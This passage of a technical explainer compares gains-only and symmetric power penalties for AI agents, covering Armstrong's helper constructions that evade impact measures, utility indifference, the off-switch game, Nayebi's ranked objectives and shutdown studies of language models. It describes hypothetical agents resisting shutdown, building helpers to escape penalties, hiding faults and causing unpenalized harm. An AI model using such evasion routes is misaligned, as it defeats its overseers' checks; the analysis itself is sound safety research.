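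An appendix reports an experiment that comes closer to a gains-only penalty on average power. Turner removed the absolute value from the symmetric formula, so that the agent is penalized when its average attainable utility rises and rewarded when it falls. He tested this with 20 random auxiliary functions and a λ of 0.01, in gridworlds where the agent learns its correct goal only later. Until it learned that goal, the agent behaved exactly like the one with the symmetric penalty. The reward for losses makes this a poor guide to a penalty that merely ignores them, since the formula would reward the agent for switching itself off if it could.

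## Which harmful plans cost nothing when only gains are penalized?

Dropping the charge for losses can make a plan cheaper but never more expensive. For any change d in measured power,

max(d, 0) ≤ |d|

The two sides are equal when d is zero or positive, and the left side is smaller when d is negative. The inequality still holds after a designer adds up several gauges, multiplies by λ or divides by a common scale, and it holds at every step of a plan. So if the baseline, the gauges and the scale stay the same, the gains-only penalty for a plan is never larger than the symmetric one.

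A plan incurs no symmetric penalty only if d is 0 on every gauge at every step, because the terms are never negative and so can't offset each other. The gains-only penalty is also zero for those plans, and for every plan that lowers the agent's measured power on some gauge and never raises it on any. A designer can't deter any of these plans by raising λ, because λ only multiplies a penalty that is already zero.

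The proof doesn't show that a gains-only agent always behaves worse, because dropping the penalty on losses can also make harmless plans more attractive. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent can earn 10 points either by a harmless plan that lowers its measured power by 8 or by a harmful plan that raises it by 5. Under the symmetric penalty, the harmless plan nets 2 points and the harmful one 5, so the agent chooses the harmful plan. Under the gains-only penalty, the harmless plan nets the full 10, so the agent chooses that one instead. The problem is harmful plans that involve no measured gain, which the gains-only penalty leaves unpenalized.

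### Destruction that brings no power

The commenter who worried in 2020 that Turner's penalty would make an agent averse to shutdown also initially expected the penalty to allow catastrophic actions that bring the agent no power, such as killing someone. They changed their mind when they noticed that it covered losses as well as gains. An agent under a symmetric penalty wouldn't press a button that blows up the earth, because it would lose its own power.

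Turner replied that penalizing only gains should work, since an agent generally has a reason to kill someone only if the death brings it power. The commenter answered with the example of an AI assistant trained to keep a person healthy. Its objective, as written, is highest when the person is dead, because a dead person can't fall ill. Killing the person wouldn't make the assistant more powerful, and people would probably switch it off afterwards.

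As with the vacuum that smashed a glass door, the symmetric penalty grows with the chance that people will shut the assistant down. If the assistant's attainable utility is 100 and people are 90% likely to switch it off, the penalty is 90. If it can make the death look natural, so that people are only 5% likely to switch it off, the penalty is 5. The gains-only penalty is zero in both cases.

An auxiliary reward function that involves the patient would work better. If it gives a point whenever the patient walks in the garden, the assistant's attainable utility for that function falls to zero when the patient dies, whether or not anyone finds out. Only a penalty that includes losses counts this drop.

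With an own-reward penalty, killing the patient can go unpenalized whether the penalty covers only gains or any change. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each day the patient isn't ill, γ is 0.99, and nobody will interfere. Once the patient is dead, the assistant's attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. It is also 100 while the patient is alive, because the optimal action is to kill the patient today. The assistant already had the power to kill and doesn't gain more by using it, so there is no change under Turner's final equation.

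Turner conceded that the agent might still do bad things, but said the penalty was aimed at catastrophes, which he had defined as existential threats. This fits his catastrophic convergence conjecture, that catastrophes result from power-seeking, but it excludes the health assistant only because the harm is too small to count as a catastrophe.

Krakovna gave a much larger counterexample, in which a general AI system rewarded for designing viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory accidentally lets one escape. This could cause a pandemic that kills most or all life on the planet. If the pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, an own-reward, gains-only penalty penalizes it for reading biology textbooks, which do make it better, but not for causing the pandemic.

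Any definition of catastrophe would include this case, so Turner's answer about the health assistant doesn't cover it. The virus escapes without anyone seeking power, but the conjecture could still be true because it is about what usually causes catastrophes. Even so, a penalty that removes the incentive to seek power leaves the laboratory as dangerous as before. Krakovna doubted the conjecture for a related reason, arguing that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all happen without anyone taking over the world, and that a superintelligent system could set one off fairly easily.

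Turner had suggested earlier in the exchange that a smart enough system would avoid smaller damage, such as broken vases, because it would get into trouble with the people who control it. That reasoning works poorly for a pandemic that kills most people, because there may be nobody left to correct the AI.

Penalizing losses would help only in some versions of the laboratory case. If the laboratory is fully automated and the pandemic leaves the AI's ability to design viruses unchanged, d is 0 and a symmetric own-reward penalty is also zero. If the AI depends on people for supplies, the pandemic lowers its attainable utility, so its task reward already gives it some reason to be careful. Suppose attainable utility would fall from 100 to 40. Skipping a safety check raises the AI's reward by 1 point but adds a 1% chance of an escape, for an expected loss of 0.6. Under the gains-only penalty,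 skipping the check has a net gain of 0.4, so the AI skips it. A symmetric penalty with λ = 1 subtracts another 0.6, which turns the gain into a net loss of 0.2, so the AI does the check.

Neither form helps if the AI doesn't foresee the escape, because the penalty depends on the AI's own predictions. If the AI does foresee it, auxiliary reward functions would reflect far more of the damage than the AI's own reward function, because any function that rewards something involving living people would show a steep loss. Krakovna considered it essential that a penalty be able to avoid side effects, and noted that designers can easily achieve this with random auxiliary rewards by penalizing decreases. A gains-only penalty lacks this ability, whichever reward functions it uses.

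### Losing power and getting it back

An agent can also lose power temporarily. Suppose the robot vacuum lends its door key to a stranger, which lowers the robot's attainable utility from 100 to 40, and takes the key back on the next step. The stranger may have done a lot of damage in between. The table gives the penalties before multiplying by λ, ignoring discounting and assuming that the robot's power stays constant if it does nothing.

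| Baseline | Action | d | Symmetric | Gains-only | Losses-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Lend the key (100 to 40) | −60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| | Take it back (40 to 100) | +60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| | Total | | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Starting state | Lend the key (100 to 40) | −60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| | Take it back (40 to 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With the starting-state baseline, the gains-only penalty for the whole round trip is zero. The robot's power can rise and fall anywhere below 100 any number of times without penalty. The symmetric penalty is 60, plus another 60 for each extra step the robot spends without its key.

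With the stepwise baseline, the gains-only penalty for the recovery is 60. The robot gets no credit for the earlier loss, so it can't reduce the penalty for a gain by losing power first. If it drops to 40 and then climbs to 150, the penalty is 110, compared with 50 for climbing straight from 100 to 150. Harmless recoveries are also penalized, so a robot whose battery runs down incurs a penalty every time it recharges.

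The robot can avoid the charge for recovery by arranging for its power to return without any further action. Suppose it climbs into a delivery crate that will take ten steps to reach a workshop, where its attainable utility will be 150. It can't do anything inside the crate. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility once it is in the crate is

0.9¹⁰ · 150 ≈ 52

That is 48 less than the 100 it had before, so the symmetric penalty is 48 and the gains-only penalty is 0. As the crate nears the workshop, the robot's attainable utility climbs to 150. It would climb just as fast if the robot did nothing at each step, so d stays at 0. The robot ends up with 50% more power than it started with, without ever incurring a gains-only penalty.

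A long enough inaction rollout closes this loophole. If the comparison runs past the tenth step, it is between a robot in the workshop with a power of 150 and one that stayed at home with a power of 100. Both forms then penalize climbing into the crate by 50. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty for the gain applies when the robot arrives at the workshop.

### Giving up options

Climbing into the crate lowers the robot's attainable utility because it takes away options. An agent can also lower its attainable utility by closing off actions it never meant to take. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued more generally that an agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future.

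In his gridworld, an agent earns its task reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The only gauge is a red button, which gives 1 point the first time any robot steps on it. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility on the gauge is γ⁸. A gains-only penalty with the inaction baseline penalizes the agent whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button. The direct corridor to the blue button runs close to the red one, so if the penalty is heavy, the agent takes a winding route of 28 moves. With γ = 0.9, the blue button is worth about 0.05 by that route, compared with 0.39 if a robot takes the direct route and arrives in nine moves.

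Under the gains-only penalty, the agent can take the direct corridor without being penalized if it first destroys its ability to turn while walking. Destroying that ability isn't penalized either. The agent then can't step on the red button as it passes, so its attainable utility on the gauge never rises. A symmetric penalty would count the lost access to the red button as a change of 0.43, and with the inaction baseline it would penalize the agent for that loss at every step.

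### The helper that restrains its maker

An agent that builds a helper has much finer control over what the penalty measures. In Armstrong's gridworld, the parts for a helper robot lie next to the agent. The agent assembles them and programs the helper to do nothing for its first two turns, then do whatever the agent wants.

With a one-step stepwise baseline, none of this incurs a penalty. At each stage, the agent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, because the helper is idle for its first two turns and can neither shorten the trip nor block it. Building the helper therefore leaves the agent's attainable utility the same as pausing would have. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing for the rest of the episode, which never incurs a penalty, and the helper can act without restriction.

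Armstrong also gave a general version, in which the agent builds the helper in a single action. The helper's instructions cover two cases. If its maker starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, the helper dismantles itself. Otherwise it gets on with the task. To compute attainable utility for an auxiliary reward function, the penalty assumes that the maker will pursue that function, so the calculation always ends with the helper in pieces. For every auxiliary reward function,

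Q(s, build the helper) = Q(s, ∅)

and d is 0. In reality the maker never pursues any of those functions, so the helper never dismantles itself. The construction needs a helper that can tell what its maker is pursuing. Armstrong suggested that the maker could signal this by how it moves, or give the helper access to its mind.

A device that isn't an agent can do the same job. One example is the machine that held Turner's agent to its original level of survival. In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner described another, a "delusion box" that keeps the agent's attainable utility constant for every auxiliary function while the agent gains catastrophic power.

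A helper also reduces the benefit of using the penalty to make a robot accept shutdown. Suppose the operators are 90% likely to switch the robot vacuum off. If it has already built a helper, it loses nothing by leaving the switch alone, because the helper will carry on with the cleaning and the operators' switch doesn't control the helper. Under the gains-only penalty, the vacuum can even switch itself off at once without being penalized, whereas the symmetric penalty would be 10.

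### Matching the baseline or staying below it

*Appendix* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how the two forms of the penalty differ once a helper exists. An agent has to travel down a long corridor to a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The gauge rewards the agent for standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

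Suppose the red button is worth 100 points and γ is 0.9. By Armstrong's formula, the agent's attainable utility is 81 when it is one move from a teleporter, 100γ³ = 72.9 when it is two moves away, and 65.6 when it is three moves away. Under a heavy symmetric penalty, the agent zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter. But it can build a helper without changing that distance, then stand still while the helper walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button, so the agent is less constrained than it seems. It does better this way if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

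With the stepwise baseline, the agent keeps the penalty at zero by doing nothing forever. If something prevents it from committing to that, its helper has to control what the agent can do. Under a gains-only penalty, the helper can take the agent apart. The agent's attainable utility then drops to zero, which is below any baseline, so there is no penalty. Under a symmetric penalty, taking the agent apart would count as a loss of 72.9. The helper avoids this loss by instead promising to teleport to the red button within two turns if the agent ever asks. The agent never asks, but because it could, its attainable utility stays at 72.9.

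The symmetric penalty is therefore zero only if the maker's measured power stays equal to the baseline, while the gains-only penalty is also zero if that power falls below the baseline. Armstrong compares the symmetric case to keeping little cash in one's pocket while carrying a bank card that could always provide more.

In either case the helper can become very powerful. Let b be the baseline, m the maker's measured power given how the helper would respond, and j what the two could achieve together if both tried. If they cooperate fully, the two can always do at least as well as the maker can with the helper's programmed response, so j ≥ m.

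| Penalty | Zero when | Joint power of maker and helper | Kind of helper that suits the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | m = b | At least b, with no upper limit | One that would obey up to a point |
| Gains-only | m ≤ b | No limit in either direction | One that ignores its maker |
| Losses-only | m ≥ b | At least b, with no upper limit | One that obeys |

A losses-only penalty is meant to stop an agent from becoming too weak, and with the inaction baseline it still does, since the pair can't be weaker than b. The gains-only and any-change penalties are meant to stop the agent from becoming too strong, but neither limits j. Armstrong's construction is a problem for both. He remarked that the opposite results would have been better for keeping an AI's impact low.

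Penalizing only gains still restricts the maker and its helper somewhat if designers use the inaction baseline. The maker could always choose to do what it is already doing, so the auxiliary reward that the pair collects can't exceed m. If m is no higher than b, the pair can't collect more than b either. A rule against the agent being able to press the red button thus becomes a rule against anyone actually pressing it. The helper may learn to teleport as long as it doesn't use that ability to press the button. This protects people only from outcomes that one of the gauges happens to describe.

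Armstrong had two reasons to think that matching the baseline isn't that hard, even though it sounds much harder than staying below it and every auxiliary function adds another equality. First, the helper can see which auxiliary function its maker is pursuing, so it has to match the baseline for only one function at a time. Second, a helper can be anything from fully obstructive to fully cooperative, so some setting in between should match exactly. Suppose the maker would have 100 without the helper, 0 if the helper obstructed it and 150 if the helper cooperated. A helper that would cooperate with probability two-thirds, and obstruct otherwise, leaves the maker with 100 on average. A gains-only penalty requires no such tuning, because the helper can always obstruct.

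The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. Almost anything useful an agent does incurs some penalty, so a badly tuned helper that adds a penalty of 3 is still attractive if the agent would incur a penalty of 10 by doing the task itself.

Flo, who summarized the teleporter post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, raised two doubts. A powerful general helper might use up so much that its maker becomes worse at every auxiliary goal, and the penalty would then rule the helper out. In the comments on *Appendix*, Flo added that the maker should incur a large penalty when it builds a helper that will weaken it, unless the weakening is reversible. Both are reasonable objections to the argument about a symmetric penalty, but they assume that losses are penalized, so they don't apply when only gains are.

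A gains-only agent still has to avoid a penalty while it builds the helper. A nearly finished helper that its maker can still reprogram could serve any goal, so it would count as a gain in power. Armstrong's answer was that the agent should write the helper's program first, make it unchangeable, and then build the rest around it. He admitted that this was the part of his argument most open to criticism. He had shown that an agent can do this in a few small worlds, and he expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations because nobody has proved that it can't.

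### Does measuring the agent's own task help?

Turner hoped the own-reward penalty would rule out such tricks, because a helper would have to limit its maker's ability to do the task they share.

Armstrong answered him with an example in which the agent builds a helper that restrains the agent for only one turn. If the agent finishes the helper on time, in N turns, the helper restrains the agent for a turn and then works on the task. If the agent finishes one turn late, the helper starts on the task immediately. The work begins at the same time in both cases, so at every stage the agent has the same attainable utility whether it keeps building or pauses. An own-reward penalty is therefore zero in both its symmetric and gains-only forms. Turner credited Ofer, a reader of his work, with noticing the problem first.

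Armstrong assumed that building the helper was close to the best plan for the task. If it were exactly the best, the agent would lose nothing by pausing, and Turner's rule for that situation would have the agent do nothing. The rule gives little protection, because it doesn't apply if even a slightly better plan exists.

### Can designers charge for the helper?

The obvious remedy is to count the helper's abilities along with its maker's, so that the penalty measures j, but the agent's designers would then have to define in advance what counts as a helper, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. A helper needn't make decisions. In his gridworld, it could be a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button toward the blue one. Measuring the boulder's power would mean asking what would happen if it decided to turn, which makes no sense. Yet he saw no clear distinction between a boulder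 that can't turn because of its momentum and a robot that can't turn because of its program.

Krakovna proposed a remedy that doesn't require a definition in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (Armstrong, 2020). She argued that inaction rollouts, which detect other delayed effects, should be able to detect the helper too. The rollout after building a helper includes whatever the helper goes on to do. In the teleporter example, the rollout detects nothing because the gauge gives reward only when the agent itself is on the red button, and the helper never goes there. Designers could choose gauges that reward a result regardless of who brings it about, including some that any helper is bound to trigger. She suggested one that gives reward for any state of the world other than the one just before the helper existed.

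That gauge would register the helper as a gain, so it works for the gains-only penalty as well as the symmetric one. But it would also register almost everything else, including a robot vacuum that rolls one step toward the kitchen and then stands idle, because the vacuum has left its starting state too. Armstrong argued more generally that the penalty for building the helper has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task in some safe way. Building a helper with precise control over the gauges may well carry the smallest penalty, and the agent incurs no more penalties once it has built it. Krakovna accepted that this comparison matters. She agreed that an agent could benefit from building a helper because a rollout can penalize ordinary actions repeatedly, such as a car steering around bends, and she called this a general fault of rollouts that needs fixing.

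Armstrong granted that rollouts restore some control. They turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists, so the helper must still avoid the outcomes that the gauges describe. This works only if the rollout uses the same default behavior as the baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing but the agent follows some other policy in the rollout, the helper can tell the imagined case from the real one. It protects its maker's measured abilities while the maker follows the rollout policy, and is unconstrained as soon as the maker does nothing. Designers who replace inaction with a safe driving policy would therefore have to replace it in both the baseline and the rollout.

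Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", and he basically agreed with Armstrong that it came from an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. He still expected a solution, because people had often declared his method doomed over problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. But this problem had remained through all his other changes to the formula, which he took as weak evidence that it was harder than the rest.

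## Should a power penalty be what keeps an agent open to shutdown?

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts or helps with people's attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
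4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

In their model, pressing the button only sends the agent a signal. The agent then chooses its own final action, so shutdown depends on its cooperation, as with the vacuum under the sofa. The table applies the requirements to both forms of penalty, assuming a rollout that includes the shutdown.

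| Requirement | Symmetric penalty | Gains-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down after a press | Penalizes obeying | Leaves obeying free, but gives no reason to obey |
| No incentive to prevent a press | Outweighs the incentive if λ is large enough | Same |
| No incentive to cause a press | Discourages self-shutdown | Leaves any motive in the task reward in place |
| Other agents obey too | Not secured | Not secured |
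| Otherwise pursues its task | Penalizes ordinary work | Penalizes useful preparation |

Both forms fall short of the last requirement by design, since designers add a penalty because they don't trust the task reward.

Soares and colleagues considered and rejected separate penalties for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button and building agents that lack one. An agent with these penalties would still do better at its task if nobody corrected it, so it would search for ways around correction that the designers' definitions had missed. They thought designers shouldn't build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. They compared using these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

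A power penalty answers part of this objection because it doesn't need a list of forbidden acts. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner also denied that the penalty works against what the agent "really wants", because the agent judges its plans by the penalized utility. But the agent still searches for plans that score well by that utility, and it benefits from any plan that raises its real power without raising its measured power, as in Armstrong's helper example.

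### Penalizing the level of power

Designers could instead penalize how much power the agent has, whether or not it has changed:

penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ · (measured power in state s)

Turner and colleagues mention an early idea of this kind, which was to minimize an agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can control what it later observes.

Unlike a penalty on changes, a level penalty applies to power the agent already has. But it also gives the agent an incentive to shut itself down. Suppose the robot vacuum's measured power is 100 while it runs and 0 once it stops, and the penalty weight λ is 0.01. The penalty is 1 point for each step it runs. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total penalty for running forever is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so a vacuum that expects only 8 points from cleaning does better by switching itself off. Standing still would avoid a stepwise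 penalty on changes, but not a level penalty, because an idle vacuum still has its power.

An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button may look for another way to be shut down. Soares and colleagues warn that if shutdown is attractive enough, an agent might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press the button. Goldstein (2024) defends building agents that want to be shut down in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. An agent that can reach its off-button would press it, and one that learned to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm. Goldstein accepts that such agents have an incentive to manipulate people but argues that the problem isn't very serious. That defense applies to an agent whose goal is shutdown, but a designer who adds a level penalty to a cleaning robot presumably wants the robot to clean.

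### Compensating the agent for shutdown

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for obeying the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that a fixed reward can be so small that the agent will accept some loss to prevent the button from being pressed, or so large that it will accept some loss to get it pressed.

Utility indifference adjusts the payment to match what the agent would otherwise have earned. Let U_N be the utility from the normal task and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if someone does, where

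f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if someone presses]

Suppose the vacuum expects 50 points from cleaning, and U_S gives 1 point for stopping after a press and 0 for carrying on. Then f is 49, so after a press, stopping is worth 50 points and carrying on is worth 49, and the vacuum stops. It expects 50 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any points to change the chance of a press. This removes the 50-point preference for ignoring the owner that remained under a gains-only penalty.

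However, the agent also won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown system working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would lower U_N by 1 point, and machinery that didn't respond would lower U_S by 1,000 points after a press. The correction f adds the 1,000 points back, so the agent avoids the 1-point loss by building machinery that the button can't stop. The reference entry *utility indifference* treats a similar correction as suspect because it contains the shutdown utility with a minus sign.

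The method can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. In another example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. Suppose the agent first builds an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10, and f raises its utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because 10 is more than 5. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this, but they expected the machinery problem to be harder.

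*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a later safety layer for agents that maximize utility. Agents with this layer do have an incentive to protect its key parts. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes worlds with forces strong enough to break the safety features.

### Making the agent unsure what people want

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot tries to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is.

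For example, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real and stops only the bad one, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 · 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision raises the average value from 2 to 6.

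This reason to wait weakens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting as long as e is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good gets 9.8 points for acting and 9.9 − 10e for waiting, so it waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Nayebi also cites a result by Garber and colleagues that, in games where the human and the robot see different things, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

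Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty helps when designers are wrong about what an agent should be uncertain about. They imagined an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Removing the preference for a longer run

Cullen and colleagues' experiments follow the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent still prefers more coins to fewer in a ten-step game, but it doesn't prefer a ten-step game to a five-step one. Disabling an off-switch mainly makes a run longer, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to do it.

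In the gridworld experiments, the agent plays the same level several times, and the trainers reduce its reward each time it repeats a game length it has already chosen. Varying the length therefore earns more than always prolonging the game. Small agents learned to choose lengths at random while still collecting coins effectively at whichever length they chose.

An agent that chooses lengths at random in a small game won't necessarily let people stop it elsewhere. Thornley's argument also requires that the agent refuse to give anything up to change the odds of shutdown, and that training make this habit hold in new situations. Even then, the agent might disable a switch by accident. If a vacuum's shortest route to the kitchen runs over the cable to its off-switch, a lack of preference about length gives it no reason to go around. A power penalty would give it a reason, because cutting the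 cable makes the vacuum more likely to keep running.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi keeps a power penalty but relies on other terms to secure shutdown. In his single-round version of the off-switch game, the assistant also sends the human a message before it acts, waits or shuts itself off. It maximizes a weighted sum of its five terms, with α₁ the largest weight and α₅ the smallest:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

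| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or for self-shutdown |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the size of any change in the probability that the off-switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average size of the change across the auxiliary functions |
| U₅, task | Between −B and B |

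The low-impact term is a symmetric penalty because it uses absolute values, and the switch-access term is symmetric too. But the low-impact term compares the expected values of the auxiliary functions in the next state instead of their attainable utilities, so it measures power only if designers choose functions that measure power.

In the July 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi compared each action with a world that stays exactly as it is, so even a shutdown people had already planned could count as a change. The version published in February 2026 uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead.

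The later version, from February, also fixes a flaw in the switch-access term. In the July version, a switch is functional if waiting and then receiving a refusal leads to a shutdown state. But it defines the shutdown states to include every state that follows a wait and a refusal, so every switch is functional and U₂ is always zero. The February version defines a shutdown state separately, as any state in which the agent is off.

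Theorem 1 holds under three conditions on the weights:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

Here |c| is the smallest nonzero low-impact penalty the assistant can incur. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three.

The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval or shuts itself off, and replaces those choices with waiting. With these weights, each replacement gains 2 · 34 = 68 points of deference. At worst it loses 44 points of truthfulness, 21 of low impact and 2 of task reward, or 67 in total, so waiting always scores higher. The same method shows that the assistant never lies, and that it picks a truthful message with no low-impact penalty if one exists.

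Nayebi calls the result the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. But shutdown is easier in this game than in the setting Soares and colleagues studied, because once the assistant has waited, the human's refusal switches it off and the assistant doesn't have to carry out the shutdown. The theorem also assumes that designers can write down all five terms correctly.

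Nayebi separately proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. That proof alone doesn't rule out relying on a task reward minus a power penalty. Such a combination is a single reward, but so is his weighted sum, which succeeds in a game that has no tampering action. His design's advantage comes from rewarding deference heavily, which a power penalty doesn't do.

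Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to terms that the agent has learned imperfectly, but the guarantee is much weaker. Breaking a rule now could bring larger rewards later, so the proof needs the loss in the current round to outweigh everything that follows. In the July version, larger weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/2, or below about 0.05 when |c| = 0.1. The gridworld agents used γ = 0.996. Nayebi says that clipping rewards would cover higher values of γ, but he doesn't derive how.

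The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It multiplies the learning and planning errors by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …

with one term for each round. At γ = 0.5 this factor is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, so even tiny errors soon make the bound useless.

Nayebi requires every agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five terms. This works when the assistant creates a copy through a recognized command, but it doesn't address Armstrong's doubt that anyone can define what counts as a helper.

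### Does a shutdown term remove the case for penalizing only gains?

In Nayebi's game, the choice between penalizing only gains in power and penalizing any change doesn't affect obedience. The proof needs only a low-impact term that stays between −1 and 0 and an option that incurs no penalty, so a gains-only term would work equally well. Deference already outweighs whatever the agent loses by letting people stop it, so designers can keep the penalty on losses, which also discourages destruction that brings no power.

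The form of the penalty matters more if designers reward obedience with a fixed bonus, which has to be larger under the symmetric penalty. Utility indifference would adjust for this difference automatically, but only if its correction covered the power penalty as well as the task reward.

A symmetric penalty can still do harm when it ranks below deference and truthfulness, because it affects what the agent tells people. Silence counts as truthful in Nayebi's game. Suppose the only auxiliary function tracks whether the vacuum will still be running, and reporting a faulty sensor would raise the chance of shutdown from 10% to 60%. The report changes the function by 0.5, so the penalty is 21 · 0.5 = 10.5 points with the weights above. The task term can offset at most 2 points, so the vacuum stays silent even if it would earn more task reward by being stopped. A gains-only term wouldn't penalize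 the report, so the vacuum's choice would depend on the task reward.

Whether this happens depends on the functions that designers choose. The February version suggests one for access to the off-switch, and Nayebi describes it as penalizing any rise or fall the assistant causes in the probability of a press. That would penalize an honest warning. But his formula takes the highest probability over everything the environment might do, so it measures whether people could press the switch. A warning that only makes them want to press it incurs no penalty.

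The switch-access term has a similar problem with repairs. If the switch is broken and the vacuum proposes to fix it, the probability that the switch works rises from 0 to 1, and the symmetric term subtracts the full 23 points for a repair that a corrigible agent should make. Designers should make this term penalize only losses, because it measures people's power over the agent.

The weights can also fail to protect the switch. Halving the switch's reliability lowers the agent's score by 11.5 points, while the low-impact term can lower it by up to 21, so the agent could score higher by making the switch less reliable if that avoids a large impact. The single-round proof rules this out by assuming that waiting doesn't affect the switch. In a longer task, where the agent chooses which actions to propose, designers would need wider gaps between the weights.

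But wider gaps don't help with ordinary work, because the third condition makes even the smallest low-impact penalty outweigh the entire task. The vacuum's first step toward the kitchen lowered its attainable utility for the bedroom by 0.081, so under a symmetric term with that gauge it would never propose the trip. A gains-only term would allow this step but block any step that brought the vacuum closer to some other gauge's goal. Designers can avoid this paralysis by using yes-or-no functions that ordinary movement doesn't affect, such as whether the off-switch is within reach. But an agent with only those functions could break every vase in the house without incurring a low-impact penalty.

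## Do the results carry over to today's language models?

The planning agents in the gridworlds had everything a power penalty needs: an explicit reward, a perfect model of a tiny world, an action that meant doing nothing, and an off state in which every attainable utility was zero. A language-model agent is a neural network that writes text, connected to a program that carries out some of that text as commands. It has none of those four things in the same form, so designers can't apply the formulas to it directly.

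### What is missing

Attainable utility is the hardest part to replace because it depends on optimal behavior. An agent can learn that behavior in a few thousand episodes in a level with 19 states. But nobody can work out the optimal way for a coding agent with internet access to pursue an arbitrary goal, and the agent doesn't work it out when it picks its next command.

Doing nothing is ambiguous too, because a model that takes no action might be waiting, refusing or agreeing to stop. In Google DeepMind's 2025 investigation *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that its next request for a problem would shut it down. Sometimes the model made no request, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, but the shutdown happened only if it made the request. With inaction as the baseline, a symmetric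 penalty would apply if the model complied by making the request, just as it did when the vacuum under the sofa obeyed its owner, but a gains-only penalty would not.

The off state is also less definite for a language model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Whether people can halt the system therefore depends partly on who controls that program. Ending a session leaves the model intact, and its operators can start another at any time, so the model's attainable utility needn't fall to zero.

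### A penalty in the reward may not become a goal

Even if designers could measure a model's power, they would still have to make the penalty influence what the model aims for. Turner, who proposed the penalty, later gave a reason to doubt that putting it in the reward would do this. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without the reward. Turner strongly disagreed with the many people who expected very capable trained agents to be reward optimizers.

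His argument rests on what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the model takes an action, receives a reward, and then the algorithm updates the network:

change in the network = step size · reward · (direction that makes the action more likely)

Reward is a multiplier in this formula. It strengthens or weakens whatever produced the action. The network needn't represent the reward or try to get more of it, and may not receive any after training.

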